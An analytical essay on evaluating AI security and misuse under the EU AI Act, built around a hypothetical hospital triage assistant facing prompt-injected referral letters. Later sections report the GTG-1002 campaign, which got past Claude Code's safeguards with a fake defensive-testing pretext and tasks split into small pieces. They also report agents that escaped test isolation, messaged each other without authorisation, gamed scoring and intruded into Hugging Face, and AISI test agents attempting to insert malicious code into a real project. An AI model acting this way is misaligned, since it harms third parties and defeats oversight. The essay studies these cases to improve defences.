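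The AI Act uses a more flexible rule. Article 15(5) requires cybersecurity solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and under Article 8 providers must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. This rule can fit both a route planner and a triage assistant, but a provider and an inspector can disagree in good faith about whether the same 1% result is acceptable. Article 9(8) narrows the disagreement a little. Providers of high-risk systems must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose, though they choose the threshold values themselves.

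CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. It also states that no set of measures can guarantee protection against every attack. Its clause on acceptance criteria shares a page with four other headings, which leaves little room for a numerical threshold for each kind of attack. The draft lets providers justify alternative measures, and a good justification would compare their results with those of the measures they replace. If the software company can't strip invisible text from one old file format and has a nurse approve those bookings instead, it should show that the nurse lets through no more attacks than the filter would have.

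The remaining rule is the safety case, a structured argument of the kind car makers use. It suits new kinds of system that have no accepted threshold yet, and reviewers can challenge any step in it. However, a safety case takes a lot of work, and good writing can make weak evidence look strong.

These rules work better together. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that thresholds for how well safeguards must work could help developers make transparent decisions about release. A safety case can justify a particular threshold. The hospital should therefore make its argument about harm first, derive a limit from it, write that limit down, and keep it fixed once testing starts.

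### Twenty malicious letters a month

Suppose the hospital expects 20 malicious letters a month. At a success rate of up to 1%, it should expect up to 2.4 successful attacks a year. If the rate were 1%, the chance of at least one success within a year would be about 91%.

Before testing, the hospital sets a limit on successful attacks for each of the three levels of severity it used for unintended uses. It will accept 12 a year that cause only inconvenience, one a year that delays care or breaches privacy, and one in 100 years that could cause lasting injury or death. It also considers having a nurse check every booking before it takes effect. If the nurse misses one malicious booking in ten, the 2.4 successful attacks fall to 0.24.

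| What one success does | Limit per year | No human check: up to 2.4 a year | Nurse checks each booking: up to 0.24 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: someone gets a slot out of turn | 12 | Pass | Pass |
| Serious: a patient loses a clinic visit | 1 | Fail | Pass |
| Critical: a patient misses urgent treatment | 0.01 | Fail | Fail |

The same 300 letters produce three passes and three fails. A secure assistant can still fail, because 300 letters are too few to show that the true success rate is low enough in those cases, even if it is zero. For the serious case without a nurse, the hospital needs a rate below about 0.42%, which 720 letters with no successes would support. Another 420 letters, if none succeeds, would turn that fail into a pass, and they might well cost less than a year of a nurse's time.

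For the critical case, stopping letters from changing urgent appointments at all is more sensible than further testing. Even with the nurse, the hospital would need about 7,200 clean trials, and few teams could write that many meaningfully different letters.

The verdict also depends on the nurse catching as many malicious bookings as the hospital assumes. In the serious case, she has to catch at least 58% of them to keep the total below one a year. The hospital can check this by adding 50 fake malicious bookings to her queue over a few months. The fakes need plausible medical reasons, because a letter clever enough to fool the assistant may well fool her too, and she would then catch fewer of the real ones that reach her than she would of obvious fakes.

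The estimate of 20 letters a month is the least certain number in the calculation. The attacker the hospital described earlier can send 400 letters in a week. At a 1% success rate, that means four expected successes, or 0.4 with the nurse. The hospital should therefore set a limit for one bad week as well as for an average year.

A human check reduces the harm but not the provider's legal duties. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

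### From red-team hours to expected harm

The calculation for the letters assumes a fixed number of attacks. For misuse, the number of people who succeed depends on how much trouble the safeguards cause them, because many will give up. In their 2025 example safety case, written with AISI, Clymer and colleagues tried to quantify this effect.

Their imaginary developer wants to show that its assistant doesn't raise expected harm above a threshold T, measured for example in deaths or financial damage a year. The argument concerns novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. It proceeds as follows:

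1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A red team tries to get them answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). This gives a curve for each tester that relates hours spent to requests fulfilled.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. It doesn't actually ban the testers, since that would waste their hours, but tells them when it would have done so. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account.
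4. Experts estimate how many people try each year, how long they are willing to spend, and how likely they are to succeed without the assistant and with an unguarded one.
5. An "uplift model" combines all this into the extra harm that the guarded assistant causes, which the developer compares with T.

The model treats safeguards purely as a delay. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day and needs r of them. With an unguarded assistant he takes r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards takes E(r) days in total, he reaches the same point later:

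**p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)**

Here p_pre(t) is his chance of success after t days with the unguarded assistant, and p_post(t) is his chance with the guarded one. The extra harm per year, U, is then

**U = a × D × ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt**

where a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage per success, p_none(t) the chance of success without any assistant, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. (The paper prints p_pre in its formula for the risk without an assistant, evidently by mistake for p_none.)

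In an invented example, 100 novices try each year to write a virus that would shut down a company. With an unguarded assistant, a novice needs 180 requests at three a day, which takes 60 days, and then has a 10% chance of success. Fifty of the 100 would spend that long, so five succeed. Safeguards raise the time to 120 days, which only ten would spend, so one succeeds. Without any assistant, those ten would each have a 5% chance, which gives 0.5 successes a year. The assistant therefore adds 0.5 successes a year with safeguards and 4.5 without them. If each success causes €2 million of harm, the assistant adds €1 million of harm a year with safeguards and €9 million without them. With a threshold of €3 million, the developer may release the assistant only with its safeguards.

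### How easily the verdict changes

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones the verdict depends on.

| Change to the example | Successes a year with safeguards | Extra harm a year | Verdict at €3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | €1 million | Pass |
| Evasion takes 30 days instead of 60, and 30 people would spend the 90 days this now requires | 3 | €5 million | Fail |
| One jailbreak, found in seven hours, answers every request and nobody fixes it | Almost 5 | Almost €9 million | Fail |
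| The assistant attracts three times as many attempts | 3 | €5 million | Fail |
| Companies keep better backups, which halves the damage | 1 | €0.5 million | Pass |

The jailbreak row is the most worrying. A user has to spend time finding a universal jailbreak only once, not for each request, and AISI's experts found one in about seven hours for the better-defended of two leading systems. If it keeps working, the safeguards delay a 60-day project by only those seven hours. Clymer and colleagues therefore rely on the developer to notice jailbreaks and train the model to resist them every 24 hours. This works when people boast about a jailbreak online, but much less well when its user keeps it secret.

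They also simulate what would happen if all safeguards suddenly failed. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to carry out their plans, and the developer promises to respond within one month. The one-month figure is an arbitrary placeholder, and the three-month figure comes from example settings in what the paper calls a "toy model".

A month is too slow for the hospital's sedative question, because a poisoner needs only one answer and can act on it the same evening. The paper leaves such fast harms as an open problem, so the hospital is better off keeping its existing fixed limit of no harmful answers from any of 100 test accounts.

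The model also assumes that a novice makes the same requests in the same order however well the safeguards work. This is less cautious than it looks, because a real novice would skip the questions that the assistant refuses and look up those answers elsewhere. Under the formula, a novice with a very well-guarded assistant can even be less likely to succeed than one with no assistant, because he is assumed to keep asking. A developer can correct this by using the larger of p_post(t) and p_none(t) at every point in time.

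The safety case also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported this assumption partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Anthropic has since reported that its newest models suspect they are being tested more often than earlier models did. A developer who used the 2025 argument in a safety case today would need new evidence for it.

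Experts guess the remaining values. If they underestimate both the number of attempts and the damage per success by a factor of three, the true harm is nine times the estimate, or €9 million instead of €1 million. Using pessimistic values throughout guards against this, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much pessimism is "crying wolf" and burdens companies for no reason.

The model is therefore weak proof that a risk is low, but it is much better for identifying what people disagree about. Someone who thinks the assistant is too dangerous has to say whether more people will try to misuse it, the safeguards will fail sooner, or each success will do more damage than the model assumes. The developer can then collect evidence on that point.

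### Who judges before the system is sold

Under the AI Act, who assesses a system depends on its legal class. The provider often assesses its own system. In other cases, the assessment must be done by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products before sale.

| Kind of system | Who judges before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk area other than biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
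| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider if it fully applies harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Product that needs outside approval, such as many medical devices | Usually the notified body that already checks the product | 2 August 2028 |
| Not high-risk | Nobody under these rules, so the buyer has to | No date |

The software company's triage assistant could fall in any of three rows. The Act's list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but the assistant sorts non-emergency requests. Mondaq reports that the draft guidelines treat the intended purpose as decisive, so the assistant is probably not on the list unless the brochure advertises help with emergencies. If it counts as a medical device that needs outside approval, a notified body has to examine it. If it is both on the list and such a device, the company follows the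 device procedure under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus. If it is neither, the hospital has to make its own assessment.

Legislators postponed both dates in 2026. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* puts the delay at sixteen months for the listed areas and twelve for products. The European Union said it postponed them because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were on the market before the new duties began. A public hospital that falls under this rule could therefore run an older assistant for several years before anybody has to show that the assistant meets Article 15.

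Notified bodies also need time to learn. Those that already check medical devices may assess AI in such devices for now, under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus adds codes for the kinds of AI a body is competent to assess, with separate codes for generative AI and for newer technologies such as agents. A body that has spent 20 years assessing infusion pumps may never have seen a prompt injection, so the company should ask which codes it holds or has applied for, and who will do the red-teaming.

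### What following a standard proves

A provider can more easily show that its system complies by following a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited. This gives the system a presumption of conformity, so an authority that doubts the system has to show what is wrong with it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that officials check whether a standard accurately reflects the law before citing it.

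Only the standard on quality management, EN 18286, has passed that review so far. It changes rather little for an assessor interested in hacking and misuse, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that "This standard changes everything". *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, connects it with Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its work. A company with excellent quality management could measure a 3% attack success rate, document it properly and still sell the assistant.

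No provider can yet claim the presumption of conformity for risk management or resistance to attack through a standard written for the AI Act, because neither draft is final. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI may do so only if it also applies standards, or the Commission's common specifications, that cover all the Act's technical requirements. With these two standards unfinished, manufacturers can't yet meet that condition through standards alone. Mondaq adds that self-assessment wouldn't take the product out of the high-risk class.

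Compliance with even a cited cybersecurity standard might prove less than a buyer expects. If the final text of prEN 18282 lets providers set their own acceptance criterion, a provider could choose a lenient limit, follow every clause and still benefit from the presumption of conformity. The hospital should therefore ask for the limit and the reasons for it, as well as the declaration of conformity.

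Other routes lead to the same presumption. Under the Act, certification under an official EU cybersecurity scheme can count towards Article 15. The Omnibus also confirms that a high-risk system satisfies Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so the software company couldn't use this route for an assistant that counts as one.

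### Certificates and audits

A certifier checks a system or company against a published list of requirements and issues a document that buyers can rely on for a set period. An auditor examines whether specific claims are true and can report both good and bad findings. An audit report is usually more useful to the hospital because it can include the 3% figure and the conditions under which testers measured it.

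Certification of AI security is still new. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in December 2025 that ETSI was developing a method for assessing conformity with its baseline standard, EN 304 223. Until certifiers agree on such a method, two of them could assess the same assistant against the standard's 13 principles and ask for quite different evidence.

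The US state of Illinois has written an audit requirement for AI into law. Requiring someone to examine a system is valuable in itself, but an auditor can reach a verdict only if the law, the developer or the customer has specified what the system must achieve. An audit can confirm that a company followed its own safety plan without showing that the plan was good enough.

### Should providers judge their own systems?

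Providers have a reasonable case for doing the assessment themselves. They know where the weak points are, can test every new version as soon as it is ready, and don't have to show their filters to outsiders. They also remain responsible if something goes wrong. An outside assessor with two weeks may spend the first learning how the product works, and few people are skilled at attacking language models. Requiring an outside body to assess every chatbot would create a long queue and probably many superficial reports.

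A provider earns money only if the answer is yes, which can weaken its testing even when everyone is honest. A tired engineer who has tried 300 letters without success has good reason to stop, and nobody else will know about the idea he didn't try. Clymer and colleagues design the red team's pay to counter this incentive. Contractors get a wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, outside bounty hunters earn money only for success, and no contractor should own shares in the developer. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than their colleagues.

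Independence alone doesn't make a test good. An outside firm gave Claude Code's Auto Mode a perfect score before Rehberger broke it. An outside assessor whom the provider chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, since the provider can hire someone else next year.

The provider can collect the routine evidence, because it does so cheaply and often. Outsiders should run the adaptive attacks and check a sample of the provider's results, at least wherever a failure could injure someone. The party that bears the harm, or a regulator on its behalf, should set the limit. For the triage assistant, the hospital would decide how many lost appointments are too many, put that number in the contract, and have the right to send in its own testers.

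### Releasing a dangerous model with limits

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Two days later, it began releasing the model. According to Axios, OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

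This is a pass with limits. Astra's abilities were too dangerous for general release, so OpenAI judged the model together with its refusals and access rules. Withholding it would have been safer against attackers, but would also have kept it from people who repair software and from the many users who want help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets. In the uplift model, restricted access reduces the number of people who can attempt misuse with the full version, and refusals increase the time everyone else needs.

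If a criminal passes as a security researcher or jailbreaks the public version, he gets around the limits and gains some or all of what OpenAI meant to withhold. OpenAI also wrote the framework, classified the model under it and decided which limits were sufficient. To check that decision, an outsider would need to know how many hours of expert effort the public version withstood, how OpenAI verifies the people with full access, and what result would have led it not to release the model.

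## Keeping the assessment valid after deployment

The hospital's decision about its hypothetical triage assistant applies to one version of the software and to the attackers and patients its testers considered. If the assistant passed in March with a nurse checking every booking, that decision can be wrong by June even if everyone did the assessment properly.

The hospital can do less about new attacks than about the other causes. AISI announced its automated jailbreak technique in February 2026, so a filter that withstood good testers in January could have been easy to bypass in March, even if its code had not changed.

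The product also changes when developers retire old language models, release new ones or make smaller edits. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, defines a system's configuration as the parameters, system prompts (hidden instructions), execution settings and integration settings that influence how the model behaves. An engineer who rewrites one sentence of the assistant's system prompt has therefore changed the configuration that the testers examined.

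A change in who uses the assistant can also change the result of the assessment. The assistant met the limit of one lost clinic visit a year on the estimate of 20 malicious letters a month. If the success rate and the nurse's alertness stay the same, it still passes with up to about 83 letters a month. If the hospital merges with two others and starts to receive 100, the expected loss rises to as much as 1.2 visits a year and the assistant fails. If the nurse gets tired and misses one malicious booking in four instead of one in ten, it fails at 34 letters a month. The hospital can include these figures in its decision as the conditions under which the decision lapses.

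### Events that should trigger a retest

ALTAI asks whether an organisation can tell when a change merits a new review, but doesn't name any such changes. CEN-CENELEC's draft has a clause of at most a page on "life cycle triggers" for testing, so providers will probably still need a more detailed list of their own. CEN-CENELEC's draft quality management standard, *prEN 18286*, has separate clauses on changes to a system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. A software company that follows the standard should have written procedures for all of these, and the hospital can ask to see them.

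Other lists are more concrete. Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a consultancy's summary of ETSI's baseline, says that organisations should treat major updates as significant changes and reassess their security. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* recommends retesting after new model versions, new tools and connectors, major changes to guardrails or policies, and new agentic workflows. HackerOne sells security testing, so it gains from retests, but the list is sensible. Its main gap is that it includes only changes an organisation makes itself, when events elsewhere should also prompt a retest.

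| Event | Example at the hospital | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer retires the old model | All tests, including expert red-teaming |
| Edited instructions or filter | The company softens the wording of refusals | Fixed sets of attacks and legitimate questions |
| New tool or data source | The assistant can read patient records | Lists of uses and attackers, then all tests |
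| New users or more of them | A merger with two other hospitals | List of uses and the estimate of harm |
| Newly published attack | A jailbreak spreads on social media | That attack and close variants, within days |
| Incident or near miss | The nurse stops a malicious booking | The test that should have caught it |
| End of security updates | The company drops the product | Nothing: replace the assistant or switch it off |
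| Six months without any of these | | Expert red-teaming |

The legal threshold for reassessment is much higher. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A newly published jailbreak does not change the system, so it can make the system unsafe without creating a duty to reassess it.

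Repeating every test after every edit would cost more than most hospitals can afford, but a fixed set of tests can run overnight. If an edit raised the success rate of hidden instructions to 2%, a test with 300 letters would produce at least one success 99.8% of the time. If the rate rose only to 0.5%, the test would produce none about 22% of the time. The test can therefore detect large increases but will miss some small ones. The company also can't add March's 300 clean letters to June's and claim 600 unless it can show that the edit didn't change how the assistant handles letters.

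None of this works unless the hospital knows about the change. Its contract should require the company to stay on a named model version, give notice before switching, and keep the old version available until the tests are finished.

### Giving the assistant access to patient records

In June the software company offers an upgrade that lets the assistant read the patient's record, so patients no longer have to list their medicines and allergies themselves. This helps patients, but it also invalidates more of the March assessment than one might expect.

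The first effect of giving the assistant access to patients' records is a longer list of unintended uses. A man who knows his wife's password could ask which of her tablets make her drowsiest, which the assistant couldn't have told him before because it didn't know what she took. A parent could read what a teenager told the doctor in confidence. Neither use requires technical skill. The likely remedy for both is a second login step before the assistant reveals anything from a record, but this helps only if the other person can't pick up the patient's phone.

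A hidden instruction in a referral letter could previously disturb the calendar, but now it might copy a diagnosis into a booking note that the clinic behind the letter can read. The nurse checks whether a booking is medically sensible, so she may well approve one that leaks a diagnosis. The earlier results, including the 1% bound, don't help to estimate this risk, because the testers counted a letter as a success if it changed a booking and never looked for leaks.

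If the hospital files a doctored letter in the patient's record, the assistant may read the hidden instruction again in every later conversation. The cap of one calendar change per letter was based on the assumption that the assistant would read each letter once. CEN-CENELEC's draft counts tampering with data that a system retrieves during use as data poisoning, just as it does tampering with training data.

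The company can contain most of this with ordinary software. The assistant should be able to open only the record of the patient who has logged in, and booking notes should offer fixed choices instead of free text. A hidden instruction could still show the patient her own record, which does little harm unless somebody else is using her account. The testers would repeat the test with the 300 letters, this time trying to cause leaks, plant another set in stored records, and check that neither set gets past the new limits.

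### Monitoring and its privacy cost

Tests before release can't show how people will use the assistant, so the hospital has to monitor its use after deployment. ALTAI asks for a process that continuously measures and assesses risks. Management Solutions describes ETSI's version as monitoring performance and reviewing logs for anomalies that may indicate misuse or new threats.

Monitoring is difficult for a hospital because the logs contain what patients tell their doctors. If 50 of the 73,000 messages a year are misuse, and an automatic monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, it would raise about 775 alarms a year, of which 45 are real. A pharmacist could easily review 15 a week, but someone who isn't treating the patient would then read about 730 legitimate messages a year. If patients learn of this, the monitoring may harm some of them by discouraging them from writing in about embarrassing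 symptoms.

Much useful monitoring doesn't require reading conversations. The number of bookings per account, the number of refusals and the time between messages would be enough to identify most appointment sellers, and these figures contain no health information. The hospital can read conversations only from accounts that stand out, hide the names from the reviewer, and tell patients plainly what it does. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, while data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. Keeping counts for a year and conversations for six months would be a reasonable compromise.

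Monitoring data should also be used to update the estimates behind the verdict. If the attachment filter starts to catch 60 malicious letters a month instead of 20, the hospital is getting close to 83 a month, the level at which the pass lapses. The actual number is 60 plus the letters the filter misses.

### Reports from people who find a way through

People who find a flaw in ordinary software can report it privately to the manufacturer, which repairs it before the details become public. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers how far this practice suits flaws in AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, they propose principles for Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes, which pay for reports, and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes, which accept them. They also advise organisations to put basic security in place first,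 because organisations without it may not handle the reports properly. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes the main benefit of these programmes as keeping safeguards fit for purpose after deployment.

Jailbreaks are usually harder to fix than software bugs. A programmer can usually repair a bug with a few lines of code and confirm that it is gone. A jailbreak may work on only one attempt in five, which makes a fix harder to confirm, and training the model to refuse one wording may leave many similar wordings that still work. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, but publishing the jailbreak makes it available to everyone, including attackers.

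Many AI companies haven't reached the point where these difficulties matter. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. A researcher who finds a jailbreak would often have to guess whether the company wants to hear about it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) argued that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to inform developers. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which looks for jailbreaks itself, so he has both experience of disclosure and a stake in it.

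The hospital can do its part with few resources. It needs an address on its website for reporting problems, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith with their own account, and a named person who reads the reports and knows where to send them. Reports need to reach the right organization because the hospital can change a booking limit, but only the software company can change the filter and only the model's developer can retrain the model.

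### Serious incidents and the AI Act's deadlines

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they happened. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline for reporting runs from when the provider learns of the incident.

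| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must also investigate, and before telling the authorities it must not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. Engineers naturally want to repair a fatal error immediately, so the company needs a procedure for preserving the evidence first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

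If a woman dies at home after the assistant offered her a routine appointment for chest pain, the ten-day reporting period starts when the company finds out. This assumes that the assistant is a high-risk system and that the postponed duties already apply. If the assistant also counts as a medical device, the AI Act only requires the company to report breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own rules for reporting injuries.

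Near misses are often more useful to an assessor than reportable incidents, because there are more of them. If the nurse stops a malicious booking, nobody is harmed and the Act requires no report, but the hospital has learned that a letter got past its filter. The contract should require the hospital and the company to share such cases with each other.

### An espionage campaign made of ordinary-looking requests

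In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for espionage. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

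The operators used the model through accounts and did not break into Anthropic or alter the model, so the criterion that failed was protection against misuse. They told the model that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and they split the campaign into small technical tasks that looked routine out of context. A tester who sent any one of those tasks might well have judged that the model was right to help.

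Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September through suspicious activity on its service. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The pattern was visible only across many requests, which at the peak came several times a second, faster than a person could type. Monitoring was therefore the safeguard that worked, but only after some of the intrusions had succeeded.

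Anthropic is the main source for all this, and outside security researchers complained that it had published too little technical evidence for others to check. Anthropic did report that the operators had to check the model's results because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which makes the attack look weaker.

The appointment seller at the hospital poses the same problem on a small scale. Each of his 50 messages describes a plausible complaint, so a filter that checks them one at a time has no basis for stopping any. The hospital should therefore test its monitoring as well as its filter. A tester could pose as the seller for a week and record how many appointments he gets before somebody notices.

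### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test asks AI agents to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment without direct internet access, and left its production safeguards off because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents found ways around the isolation, exchanged messages that OpenAI had not authorised, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers.

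OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published a month later, attributes the main intrusion to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. According to OpenAI, they took dangerous actions "that no human directed".

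*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages without authorisation, although their environments were meant to be separate. The agents were trying to cheat on their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Within four hours, the agents had a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheated answers, which was wasted effort because OpenAI's version of the program didn't check for what they were trying to fake. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the others.

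In a later OpenAI test built on ExploitGym, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. This is somewhat reassuring for people who use ChatGPT, though the figure is OpenAI's own and covers one kind of task. The finding matters for retesting because a result from one configuration may be very weak evidence about the same model in another.

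Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the extent of this activity, and they restarted the tests after repairs. OpenAI also had monitors that read the models' written reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

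A hospital needs the same arrangement on a smaller scale. A nurse who notices a strange booking at night must know whom to call, and that person must have the authority to disconnect the assistant from the calendar.

### Why neither criterion covers it

CEN-CENELEC's draft defines cybersecurity for AI as resilience against "malicious third parties" who exploit the system's vulnerabilities, but nobody attacked OpenAI's models. The draft also limits cybersecurity incidents to events that affect the AI system or its own assets, which don't include Hugging Face's servers. For Hugging Face this was an ordinary attack, and an assessor could judge how well its defences held. But that assessment would cover only the victim's security and leave out the model that did the damage.

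The criterion on unintended uses does not fit this case well either. OpenAI's staff used the models only for the hacking test they intended. Safeguards against misuse are designed to detect people with harmful aims, and no such person was involved. The AI Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, which could cover agents that prompt one another to misbehave, but it would not cover an agent that cheats alone.

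The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident within the same fortnight. From 25 to 28 July, agents in one of its hacking tests took action against real people and organisations. The institute ran the test 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no harm that the institute knows of.

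| | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the harmful act | Human operators | No human | No human |
| Safeguards against misuse | On, but the operators got past them | Deliberately reduced | Cyber filters off |
| Internet access | Available | Restricted, but the agents got around this | Allowed |
| Result | A few successful intrusions | Access to servers and some private data | Failed attempts |
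| Who noticed first | Anthropic | Hugging Face | AISI |

AISI's agents faced no barrier to the internet, so its incident is weaker evidence about escaping from isolation, but it is better evidence that the behaviour isn't limited to one company's models or test environment. AISI contained the incident quickly, within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had stretched over several days. The time from the first harmful action to its discovery would be a more useful figure than the time from discovery to containment.

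Such cases are no longer rare. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar behaviour on the same day as AISI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. In October, AISI published an investigation of its own incident. In September, it had reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

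### A wider "unintended use" or a separate criterion

One way to close the gap is to count the system's own actions as unintended uses. This needs no new form or committee. ALTAI already includes questions about damaging effects from design and technical faults as well as from misuse, and an assessor who works from hazards can add a row for "the assistant cancels somebody's appointment though nobody asked it to". Article 9 of the AI Act also covers the foreseeable risks of intended use, and since July 2026 a provider of an agent with internet access would struggle to argue that this risk is unforeseeable. Some of the remedies are the same, because a limit on calendar changes works whether a criminal, a careless patient or the assistant itself makes the change.

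The case for a separate criterion starts from the fact that a use has a user. If "unintended use" includes what a system does unprompted, people will look for somebody who used it wrongly, and in these incidents they would find only testers doing their jobs. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, already has his own name for it, "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants a wish in a way its owner never meant. OpenAI concluded that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports. (Alignment is the extent to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend.)

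The stronger argument is that the tests also differ. Testers check resistance to attack by attacking the system, and check safeguards by sending it forbidden requests. To test the system's own conduct, they give it legitimate tasks, some very hard or impossible, and count how often it exceeds its permissions in order to complete them. A developer could do excellent work on the first two tests and never run the third. Part of the remedy differs too. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken tasks, ask for clarification and stop safely, none of which would keep out a hacker.

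A separate criterion is better for agents that act on their own for hours, because under a shared heading assessors can easily mark the item as complete after considering only people. The separate criterion needs its own metric and acceptance criterion. For a product that can only rate urgency, reply and book, one extra row in the list of unintended uses is probably enough, as long as somebody tests it.

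To give the hospital's assistant an impossible task, testers could fill every slot for two weeks, then send 300 honest requests from patients who need to be seen within days. The assistant should say that no appointment is free and pass the urgent cases to a nurse. It fails if it moves another patient or marks a routine complaint as urgent to unlock a reserved slot. The testers should switch off the software limit on cancellations for this test, because otherwise they would be measuring the limit instead of the assistant's behavior. They should also run the test on a copy of the calendar with invented patients and no connection to the real one.
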